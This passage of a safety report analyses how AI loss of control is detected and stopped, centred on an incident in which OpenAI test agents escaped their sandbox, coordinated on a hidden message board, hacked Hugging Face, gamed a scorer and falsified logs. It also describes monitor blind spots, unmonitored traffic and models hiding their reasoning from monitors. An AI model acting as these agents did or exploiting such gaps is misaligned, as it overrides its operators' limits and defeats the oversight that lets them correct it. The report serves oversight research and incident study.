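Knight also had fairly favourable conditions for noticing and stopping the problem. The software wasn't hiding anything, the losses appeared on a screen, and Knight owned all eight servers. An AI company might have none of these advantages.

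### Stopping first and asking afterwards

Stock exchanges and nuclear plants deal with fast failures by stopping the process automatically as soon as a measurement crosses a set limit. People work out afterwards whether the alarm was real, so the response isn't delayed while they verify the problem and decide what to do.

During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the price of a widely traded US stock-index future fell 5% in four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic mechanism paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices then stabilised. CME Group (2010), which ran the market, said the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company was praising its own mechanism, but the timing supports its account.

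The US also had market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all share trading when prices fall too far. They dated from 1988 and didn't trigger that day, so regulators later lowered the thresholds, as WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* reports. Under the current rules, described in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% it ends for the day. The first two halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m. Each stock also has its own breaker, which pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds.

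Exchanges regularly use and test these mechanisms. The market-wide breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, according to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021). A rule filing with the SEC requires an exchange to join every industry-wide test of the breakers and to help produce a report within six months of any halt.

However, a circuit breaker responds only to the quantity it measures. Knight's router bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others, so its effects on a broad index would have largely cancelled out. Yet 37 stocks moved by more than 10%, and Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

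The nuclear equivalent is the scram, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines as the sudden shutdown of a reactor, usually by rapidly inserting control rods. The rods absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. An operator can start a scram, but the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects safety systems to start automatically for any fault that typically develops in under 30 minutes, so plants should need no human action for about the first half-hour. If harm doubled every five minutes, it would grow 64-fold in that time.

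The half-hour is needed because operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms without yet understanding the situation. Knight's staff made this sort of mistake when they removed the working code. The ONR lets operators start a safety system themselves, but they must not be able to cancel one that is responding correctly. It accepts faster human action in simple cases, such as when a crane driver can see the fault and the safe response is always to stop the crane. A company could put its engineers in a similar position by telling them to pause the system first, whatever the fault is.

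US law also covers failures of the shutdown equipment. Under the reactor design criteria in the eCFR, the online federal code of regulations, no single failure may disable the protection system, and operators must be able to test it while the reactor is running. The system must go into a safe state if it loses power and be separate enough from the ordinary controls that a fault in them doesn't disable it. The regulator still plans for a failed scram (emergency shutdown), which NRC's *Anticipated transient without scram (ATWS)* counts among the worst-case accidents.

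Radioactive material in a reactor's core keeps producing heat even after a successful scram, so the US criteria require a system to remove that heat. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor shut down automatically, but cooling water escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and part of the core melted.

### Whether AI systems have a trigger and a safe state

Stock market circuit breakers and automatic reactor shutdowns both depend on a measurable trigger and a known safe state. An exchange can measure an index, and closing the market for 15 minutes does limited harm. A reactor has sensors for temperature and pressure, and it is stable once the control rods are in and the cooling works.

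A company can set a session to halt automatically if too many copies of a model are running, if they use too much computing power, or if one connects to a forbidden address. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models can already pause a session. But no instrument measures misbehaviour in general. The same command to delete files might be routine maintenance or sabotage, depending on what the user asked for. A monitor that reads the model's chain of thought can judge which it is, but much less dependably than a gauge measures pressure. A capable AI system that knew its limits might also keep just inside them, whereas a share index can't deliberately avoid the 7% fall that halts trading.

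A safe state is easier to find for an AI system than for a reactor, at least if the system is confined to its developer's own machines. A halted model takes no further actions, and the company keeps the weights, so it can restart the model after a false alarm. Shutdown can still leave problems behind, as it does with a reactor's leftover heat. Programs that an agent started may keep running after the agent stops, and a half-finished change to a hospital's database may be worse than a complete one.

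Gruetzemacher recommends automatic breakers mainly for accidental loss of control, for example when many AI agents react to one another too quickly for people to intervene. Cutting the connections between the agents stops the process. He wants a breaker to disconnect the system if the breaker fails, and systems to restart in a restricted "safe mode" while people look for the cause. Against a system that is deliberately trying to escape control, he prefers a series of increasingly severe measures, which people authorise and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The response then includes the time people need to verify and decide, and the system may be using every hour of it.

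How easily a breaker should trip depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Suppose a trigger wrongly halts one in a thousand harmless sessions at a company that runs a million a day. Those thousand false alarms would be a nuisance if each paused one session for a minute, but the company couldn't operate if each shut down its whole service. For measures such as cutting off power to whole regions, a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for these measures, except perhaps with extreme thresholds in case people have already lost the ability to respond. Otherwise, he would require extremely confident verification first, which he concedes people may be unlikely to get quickly.

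## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, from first sign to shutdown

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI found out more than a week later. Most of the response time is on record. The dates here come mainly from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, and times are in UTC. The figures for scale come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did the investigation.

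### What the agents did

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off some safeguards to find the limit of what its models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, without internet access. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

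Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents stuck on such a task looked for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages on an internal service that supplied them with software, and the service became a message board. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

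Most of the agents broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how an automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had got their answers. They weren't after the answers themselves, since within hours of finding one another they had worked out how to produce correct ones without doing the tasks. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

Many agents also noted openly in their chain of thought that the attack was outside their task, and then carried on. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched its transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six considered it.

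### The signs before the break-in

The first signs came two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to force its way onto the internet and failed. On 12 May, another agent posted the first message on what became the board, asking whether anyone had a file it needed. The message was on OpenAI's own servers, so the first premise of the detect-and-stop assumption held, but the second failed because nobody was looking. At the time, OpenAI monitored chains of thought mainly in models that its staff used for coding, and much less in models in training and testing.

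Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told or what it recommended. Testing continued, and in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board. The third premise (that the news reaches people who can act) therefore probably failed here.

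On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service both as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test. This time the fourth premise failed, because people saw and verified the signs but decided not to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for the decision. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so everyone expected to see hacking. The same alert would have been harder to dismiss if the agents had been doing an unrelated task, such as booking flights.

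The next sign came by accident, when the agents used the service so heavily that it went down late on 4 July, which set off another alert on 5 July. Responders found that something had taken administrator control of the service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it without the flaw the agents had used, and reported the flaw to the software's developer. OpenAI also paused some evaluations while it responded. For about two days, all five premises seemed to hold.

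But OpenAI had treated the problem as a software vulnerability. The people leading the response didn't understand that agents were coordinating, although on-call staff had established this a week earlier. This was another failure of the third premise, this time inside a single company's security operation. Testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight and had started a new message board by the afternoon of 8 July.

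The rebuild erased the old messages but not what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when the old board existed. Its later review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and improvising ways to communicate, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one training run. Fixing one vulnerability made the misbehaviour less visible for a few days but didn't remove the cause. In the earlier arithmetic, that kind of repair lowers *v* and leaves *s* much the same.

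OpenAI had also received a more general warning. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had e-mailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. According to the newspaper, which saw the messages, the executives put the schedule first, replying that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time.

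### From the break-in to the alarm

Agents first extracted confidential information from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, and ran their own commands there that afternoon. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold in one server process to administrator access in several parts of the company's infrastructure. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. At the peak, over 90% of the established agents on the board had joined in.

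The second premise did not hold in this incident. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the signs during the whole three days, even though the agents were posting thousands of messages on OpenAI's own servers and explaining their plans in text.

The attack ended without any action by OpenAI's incident responders. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks some external process probably killed them. The remaining agents kept going and downloaded source code on 13 July. Hugging Face locked them out that day, two days after the break-in began, without knowing what the intruder was. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

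Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI had read about the breach, but nobody there recognised it as the work of the company's own agents, so the second premise failed again.

The alert that finally mattered came at 12:03 on 19 July, when the security tool flagged unusual account activity on the same internal service. Agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the earlier attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was somewhat lucky to get this alert. If these agents had been quieter, it might have had to wait for Hugging Face to identify the attacker. Hugging Face probably would have done so eventually, because its investigation had already turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

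The two companies connected the attack to the agents on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the next day.

### Stopping the agents

OpenAI began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert and before it knew about the link to Hugging Face. By 20 July it had blocked all new runs. The third and fourth premises held this time, and the response was reasonably quick.

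At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. At 16:48, an agent created an administrator account, which responders deleted at 00:55 the next morning. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents tried to use the security tool's credentials, but an agent trying to avoid shutdown would have had good reason to use them and nearly three hours to do so.

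Stopping every copy took much longer. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the research model's family. On 25 July, OpenAI ended all training and inference (running a model to get outputs) for the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) from the same family. OpenAI had taken six days to discover that the 23 July report was wrong. The checkpoint had seen little use, and there is no indication that it did any harm.

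OpenAI lost track of a copy of the model, even though the conditions for testing the fifth premise were close to ideal. The company controlled the machines the model ran on, the model wasn't resisting shutdown, and, with journalists and politicians watching, the company had a strong incentive to be thorough.

Stopping the agents also didn't remove what they had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had stored and used them to regain administrator access to the service. METR found that a later wave of agents rediscovered the old message board after 13 July and took up some of its practices. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

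### How long each step took

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team sees the message board (around 26 May) | Testing stopped (20 July) | 55 days |
| On-call staff advise against stopping (27 June) | Testing stopped (20 July) | 23 days |
| Agents breach Hugging Face (11 July) | OpenAI's alert (19 July) | 8 days |
| OpenAI's alert (19 July, 12:03) | First runs stopped (19 July, 17:37) | 5 hours 34 minutes |
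| OpenAI's alert (19 July) | Last known shutdown (29 July) | 10 days |

By a strict count, the response took 82 days, from the failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May to the stray checkpoint on 29 July. That count is a bit harsh, since one failed attempt by one agent might not have alarmed many people. The 55 days are harder to excuse, because employees had already seen agents doing things OpenAI had forbidden when that period began.

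OpenAI spent very little of the 55 days on the shutdown itself. Once it took an alert seriously, it verified the problem, decided what to do and began to act in under six hours. For nearly all of the remaining time, somebody at the company had seen part of the problem, but the information either didn't reach the right people or didn't persuade them. Knight Capital's staff had the same trouble, over minutes rather than days.

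The eight days between the breach and the alert are the more worrying number for a faster or more destructive system. The agents' harm didn't keep doubling, but if it had doubled daily, it would have grown 256-fold in that time.

### Whether a better monitor would have been enough

OpenAI has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and testing. It claims that its current monitor would have caught the first relevant activity in July and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

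Agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, and the first confidential data left Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, just over three days later. A monitor that missed the first two days of misbehaviour could still have given a day's warning before that data left.

The number of agents also supports the claim. If a monitor has a chance *p* of flagging any one misbehaving agent, its chance of flagging at least one of *n* agents is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, if the chances are independent. METR found that 53 agents had posted on the main board within three hours of its first message, about two days before the breach. A monitor that caught only 5% of such agents would have had a 93% chance of flagging at least one of the 53. At 1%, the chance would have been 41%. These figures are too optimistic, because the agents ran on closely related models and reasoned in similar ways, so a monitor that missed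 one could easily miss them all. But the agents were so explicit in their reasoning that a monitor reading it would have missed them only if it had a very large blind spot.

However, OpenAI built this monitor after it knew what had happened. It says hindsight made it better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident, so the monitor should do well on that case. The company published no detection rate for the replay and no count of false alarms. False alarms would matter here because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 harmless runs, staff would have 200 false alarms to sort through. OpenAI also says that cheating is hard to distinguish from finding a clever shortcut in training. METR didn't test OpenAI's claim about the monitor, since checking the company's report was outside its remit.

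The records a monitor would read may also be unreliable. The agents worked hard to falsify the logs of their own actions to fool the scorer. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. METR, however, found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave it (about 7%). OpenAI and METR may be describing different logs. All the false entries METR found were small, obvious tests, and it found no sign that agents had manipulated their chain of thought. A monitor reading the agents' reasoning in July would still have had good evidence, but a more careful system might leave none.

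The biggest problem with the claim is that OpenAI already had more than a day's notice. It received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, 14 and six days before the breach. Staff investigated both, but testing continued or resumed each time. Another alert on 9 July would have helped only if staff had responded to it differently. OpenAI has since written rules that tell staff to pause an activity they can't quickly clear, which is arguably a more important change than the monitor. If those rules had applied on 27 June, the responders would probably have had to stop the test, because what they had found was real.

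### Why the harm was limited

On the reassuring reading, oversight eventually worked, because people found the problem, stopped the agents and told the public, and the damage was modest. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The agents tried to change one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but the change never went live. The agents rarely considered hiding from people, as opposed to automated checks. The conditions were also unusual, with impossible tasks, very large budgets for reasoning and several safeguards switched off. When OpenAI later gave models the instructions and software setup from its public products, their tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure in this test fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments.

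The incident also doesn't meet this report's definition of a loss of control, although Booth reports that observers called it the first real-world case. The agents acted outside anyone's control for several days, but people regained control with little effort once they tried.

I would give all this less weight than OpenAI does, mostly because of the order of events.

The attack was over by 13 July and OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, so OpenAI's efforts to detect and stop its agents came too late to protect Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own defenders protected it, with help from the unexplained halt on 12 July. The agents' interest in the attack had also faded because they weren't finding anything useful about the scorer.

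The agents had administrator access to another company's systems, and the damage was small largely because they happened to use it to look for clues about a test. Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The eight-day delay would have been the same whatever the agents were trying to do, and they were making little effort to avoid human attention.

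The fact that the safeguards were off is not very reassuring, because companies often remove them when they test unreleased models. OpenAI's monitoring was therefore weakest where only OpenAI could have noticed a problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI's setup.

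### What the outside investigators could check

Most of this timeline relies on OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood deserve credit for what they found, but they had only three people and six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI limited the period they could examine to 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the first message, the internal team's observation in May, the alert of 19 July and the entire shutdown. Their review also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the final text, although METR states that nothing important was removed without disclosure.

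The investigators had over a thousand extremely long transcripts, more than they could read themselves, so they handed much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. METR noticed no lies, but wasn't confident that it would have caught them. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Jackson and Ford (2026) in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

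The original plan was for a two-day visit. OpenAI later estimated that the transcripts available on the first two visits contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators learned that agents had successfully falsified some of their records only on the third visit, in mid-August, when OpenAI supplied a nearly complete set of transcripts. OpenAI did not have to invite them back, and without that visit the public account would be noticeably milder. Jackson and Ford object that the company that built the model "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". METR acknowledges that it was aware a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

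OpenAI's own report has gaps on the points that matter most for the five premises. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the report omits the instructions researchers gave the agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that it contains essentially none of the models' reasoning in their own words and none of the employees' reasoning. The missing employee reasoning is the more serious omission. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but it doesn't explain what the team did after seeing the message board in May, or why the on-call staff thought on 27 June that the test could safely continue. No outsider has been able to ask the people involved these questions and publish their answers.

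## What monitoring catches and what it misses

OpenAI's agents planned their attack on Hugging Face in writing, on OpenAI's own servers, but no monitor was reading what they wrote. Even an excellent monitor would have made no difference unless it was reading those records, and somebody would still have had to look at its alerts.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

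### What each kind of monitor reads

Infrastructure alerts come from ordinary security tools, which monitor activity such as network traffic, logins and changes to account permissions. One such tool raised the alerts at OpenAI on 27 June and 19 July. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its most sensitive systems, so that copying a model's weights (several terabytes) would take longer and be easier to spot. These tools don't rely on anything the model writes about itself. But Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* notes that they are mainly meant to catch outside attackers and malicious employees. An agent that falsified the results of a safety experiment might touch only files it had permission to edit, which would not trigger an alert.

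Action monitors are usually AI models that read the commands an agent runs, the code it changes and the results it gets back. People can also do this job, but not very well. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, usually asks the user before it runs an unfamiliar command. Anthropic found that users review these commands poorly, probably because nearly all of them are harmless and users stop being careful. Most users also let the tool change code without asking.

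Since an action doesn't always reveal its purpose, companies also monitor the chain of thought. OpenAI's long-running model, for instance, stated in its reasoning that it was trying to get around a security scanner. A monitor that read only its actions would have had to infer this. The drawback is that the model itself writes the evidence. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research that found monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

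Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity, the numbers the network computes as it works. In May 2026 Anthropic published tools called natural language autoencoders, which translate patterns in these numbers into text. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, a newsletter article, explains that the translations are rough but can reveal signals that never appear in the model's written reasoning. In safety tests, the translations exposed a gap between the model's internal activity and the reasoning it wrote.

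Any of these monitors can check steps one at a time or review a whole session. Reviewing whole sessions matters most for agents that run for hours or days, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to something nobody would have approved.

Monitors also differ in when they act. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which reviews sessions afterwards, from measures that block an action before it happens. Only blocking helps against harm that happens all at once. A monitor that processes the day's sessions overnight can delay an alert by most of a day.

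### Coverage

OpenAI missed the July attack largely because it did little monitoring of models in training and testing. Anthropic's monitoring also had gaps. In February 2026, its main monitor for Claude Code ran on at least 10% of code edits and commands, for more than 90% of employees. Each run covered the whole session up to that point, so a later run could include a bad action that the monitor had initially skipped. If an agent took 20 more actions after a bad one, there was an 89% chance that at least one run included it (1 − 0.9²¹). If the bad action was the agent's last, the chance was only 10%. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommended raising coverage to nearly 100%.

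By August, Anthropic was checking some kinds of internal traffic completely and others hardly at all. The shares below come from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page document. The last column is a calculation that assumes the monitor detects all misbehaviour in the traffic it checks and that each case of misbehaviour is a single item of traffic.

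| Internal traffic | Share checked | Cases needed for an even chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from common agent software | All | 1 |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% | 3 |
| Other reasoning with signs of tool use | 5% | 14 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 347 |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 3,466 |

According to the blogger, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" all happened in traffic where the company checked only 0.2% of items. Even a perfect monitor would have had a one in 500 chance of reading any given item.

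In another case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started several sub-agents, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs on the cluster. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check this.

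Anthropic also discovered its models' break-ins late. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic went back through the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search eventually covered about 481 million transcripts and found four tests in which models had reached the open internet. Anthropic could do this only because it had kept the transcripts. Good records can help a company detect misbehaviour it missed at first, although in this case the detection came too late to protect the organisations concerned.

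A company can also believe that a safeguard is running when it isn't. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting at Anthropic turned off the dangerous-biology filters for outside contractors who give feedback on its models, affecting about 133 million exchanges. The same setting turned off the logging of suspicious messages, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lack of flags over those eleven months therefore didn't show whether anyone had asked for anything dangerous. Anthropic later used another model to search the stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse. These filters look for misuse by people, but a monitor for misbehaviour by AI systems could fail silently in the same way. One precaution would be to regularly run a known bad session through the monitor and check that it raises an alert.

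Developers do not monitor all use of their AI systems, and may be unable to monitor some of it. Anthropic reported in February that it did not monitor the use of Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security work, which runs on classified cloud services.

Gaps in coverage are probably the easiest weakness to repair, since closing them mostly takes computing power and some loss of privacy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of agents.

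### Attacks that a monitor never catches

Wider coverage helps only if the monitor can detect misbehaviour in what it covers. Anthropic tested this for its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, using 40 simulated attacks with 10 monitoring trials for each. Axios reports that the monitoring caught 8 of the attacks in every trial, 12 in only some trials, and 20 in none.

Anthropic's monitoring missed 20 of the 40 attacks on every trial, far more than random misses would explain. If a monitor had an independent 50% chance of missing each attack on each trial, it would miss the same attack ten times in a row with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The expected number of attacks it never caught would then be about 0.04 out of 40.

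Axios also gives the monitoring's overall success rate as 50%, which is a bit generous because it counts every attack caught at least once in ten trials. The average rate in a single trial must have been between 23% and 47%, depending on how often the monitoring caught the 12 attacks it detected in some trials but not others. But even at 23%, if misses were random, only about 7% of attacks (0.77¹⁰), or 3 out of 40, would have been missed in all ten trials, and half were.

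The misses were therefore systematic. For 28 of the 40 attacks, running the monitor ten times gave the same answer as running it once. An agent that happened on one of the 20 attacks in the blind spot could probably repeat it every day without setting off an alert, even though the monitor would have many chances to catch it.

Adding a different monitor might help where running the same one again doesn't. Suppose two monitors each have a permanent blind spot that covers half of all attacks. If the blind spots are unrelated, only a quarter of attacks get past both, but if they are identical, the second monitor adds nothing. Monitors built from the same model, or from the model they are watching, are more likely to share a blind spot. METR recommended that Anthropic use several different models for its most important reviews. It also thought that a prompt that triggered misbehaviour in one copy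 of Claude could plausibly work on the copy monitoring it.

Anthropic's monitor had done much better on easier material. It caught 91% of 187 simulated sessions with subtle attacks, 98% of a set of 46, all 37 in another set, and all 5 real sessions that staff had edited to include an attack. Some of these attacks came from older and weaker models. The smaller samples also leave a lot of room for error. A monitor that missed 8% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 37, and one that missed 45% would have the same chance of catching all 5.

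In a paper published on 23 November 2026, AISI researchers showed that a monitor can miss far more attacks when the attacks are prepared differently (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*). They tested a retired monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which read the actions and reasoning of an agent doing routine cloud-computing jobs. They had secretly given the agent a harmful side task, such as disabling two-factor authentication. Against standard attacks, the monitor missed 0.2% to 0.5% of the successful harmful actions. When the researchers changed only how they prepared the attacks, it missed up to 23%.

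A detection rate depends on both the monitor and the attacks used to test it. A company that reports 99% may have an excellent monitor or may have used attacks that were easy to catch, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing how it designed the attacks.

### False alarms

A monitor also has to avoid flagging harmless sessions. Suppose a company runs a million sessions and 10 of them are bad. Its monitor catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. That gives 9 true alerts among about 1,009, so more than 99% of the alerts are false.

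In general, if *b* is the share of sessions that are bad, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When bad sessions are rare, the workload depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, *f*. In the example, raising the detection rate to 100% would add only one true alert. Cutting *f* to 0.01% would remove 900 false alerts, and about 8% of the remaining alerts would be true.

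The example is similar to what companies find. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarizes one of Anthropic's system cards, the documents that developers publish about their tests of a new model. It reports that in after-the-fact monitoring, Anthropic found models circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of their outputs and behaving in clearly dishonest ways in fewer than 0.0002%, or fewer than two in a million. The true rates could be higher, because these figures include only the cases that the monitoring caught.

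Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code raised about 10,000 flags a week in February. A second model discarded common kinds of false alarm, and another tool summarised what was left. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. By August the company was sending about 50 sessions a week for human review. If the researcher in February had picked 20 flags at random, a given true alert would have had a 0.2% chance of being among them, so whether the researcher saw it depended almost entirely on the automated filter. The tests that produced the 91% detection rate did not include that filter. If it had discarded a fifth of the real cases the monitor flagged, the rate would have fallen to 73%.

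In principle, a second check can filter out nearly all the false alarms. In the million-session example, a second check that was as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes would reduce the 1,009 alerts to about 9, of which 8 would be true. But a second model that misjudges the same harmless sessions as the first will leave most of the false alarms in place.

People who receive mostly false alarms also learn to expect them. Knight Capital's staff didn't read their 97 e-mails, and OpenAI's staff checked a real alert in June and let the test continue. A company can tolerate more false alarms if responding to each one takes little effort, for example if the monitor pauses a single session and prompts the user to review it.

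### Cases in which monitoring worked

OpenAI added a monitor to its long-running model after internal use revealed failures that its tests had missed. When the monitor pauses a session, the user can let the model continue if nothing is wrong. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt people less often. That tuning is reasonable but needs care, because a monitor that interrupts less may also miss more.

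OpenAI's examples of what the monitor missed in the replay test show roughly what "low severity" means. In one, without good reason, the model explored other machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter some belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on its machine. The command did no harm, partly by luck, because it timed out. The replay was an imperfect test because the model didn't always try the same thing the second time. OpenAI wrote in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access.

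Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026. The company had introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before employees could use it widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after this review, in monitored internal use. A day was too short to test how the model would behave over long tasks with network access.

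These cases are good evidence that monitoring can catch what testing misses. They are weaker evidence that it can catch a system that tries to avoid notice, because OpenAI's model openly described what it was doing in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

### Why newer models are harder to monitor

Companies tightened their test environments quickly after the summer's break-ins. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that companies' ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the models. AISI's results are consistent with this. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might deteriorate. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable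 were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. No model AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes. In February, Anthropic had put Opus 4.6 at about 3.3 minutes on a different set of problems.

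A model that can do mathematics without writing out its reasoning may still need to write a great deal to plan and carry out an attack that takes days. But some dangerous decisions need very little thought. METR argued in its review that a model might benefit from not writing down simple reasoning about whether to cheat, because a monitor then couldn't read it.

Newer models also have more control over what they write in their reasoning. When AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent ones did this better than older ones. They still had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words, which is somewhat reassuring for long tasks. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* describes another study in which researchers told Opus 4.6 to hide its real reasoning, and it did so every time. Both experiments measure what models can do when instructed. AISI has no figures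 on how often they do it unprompted.

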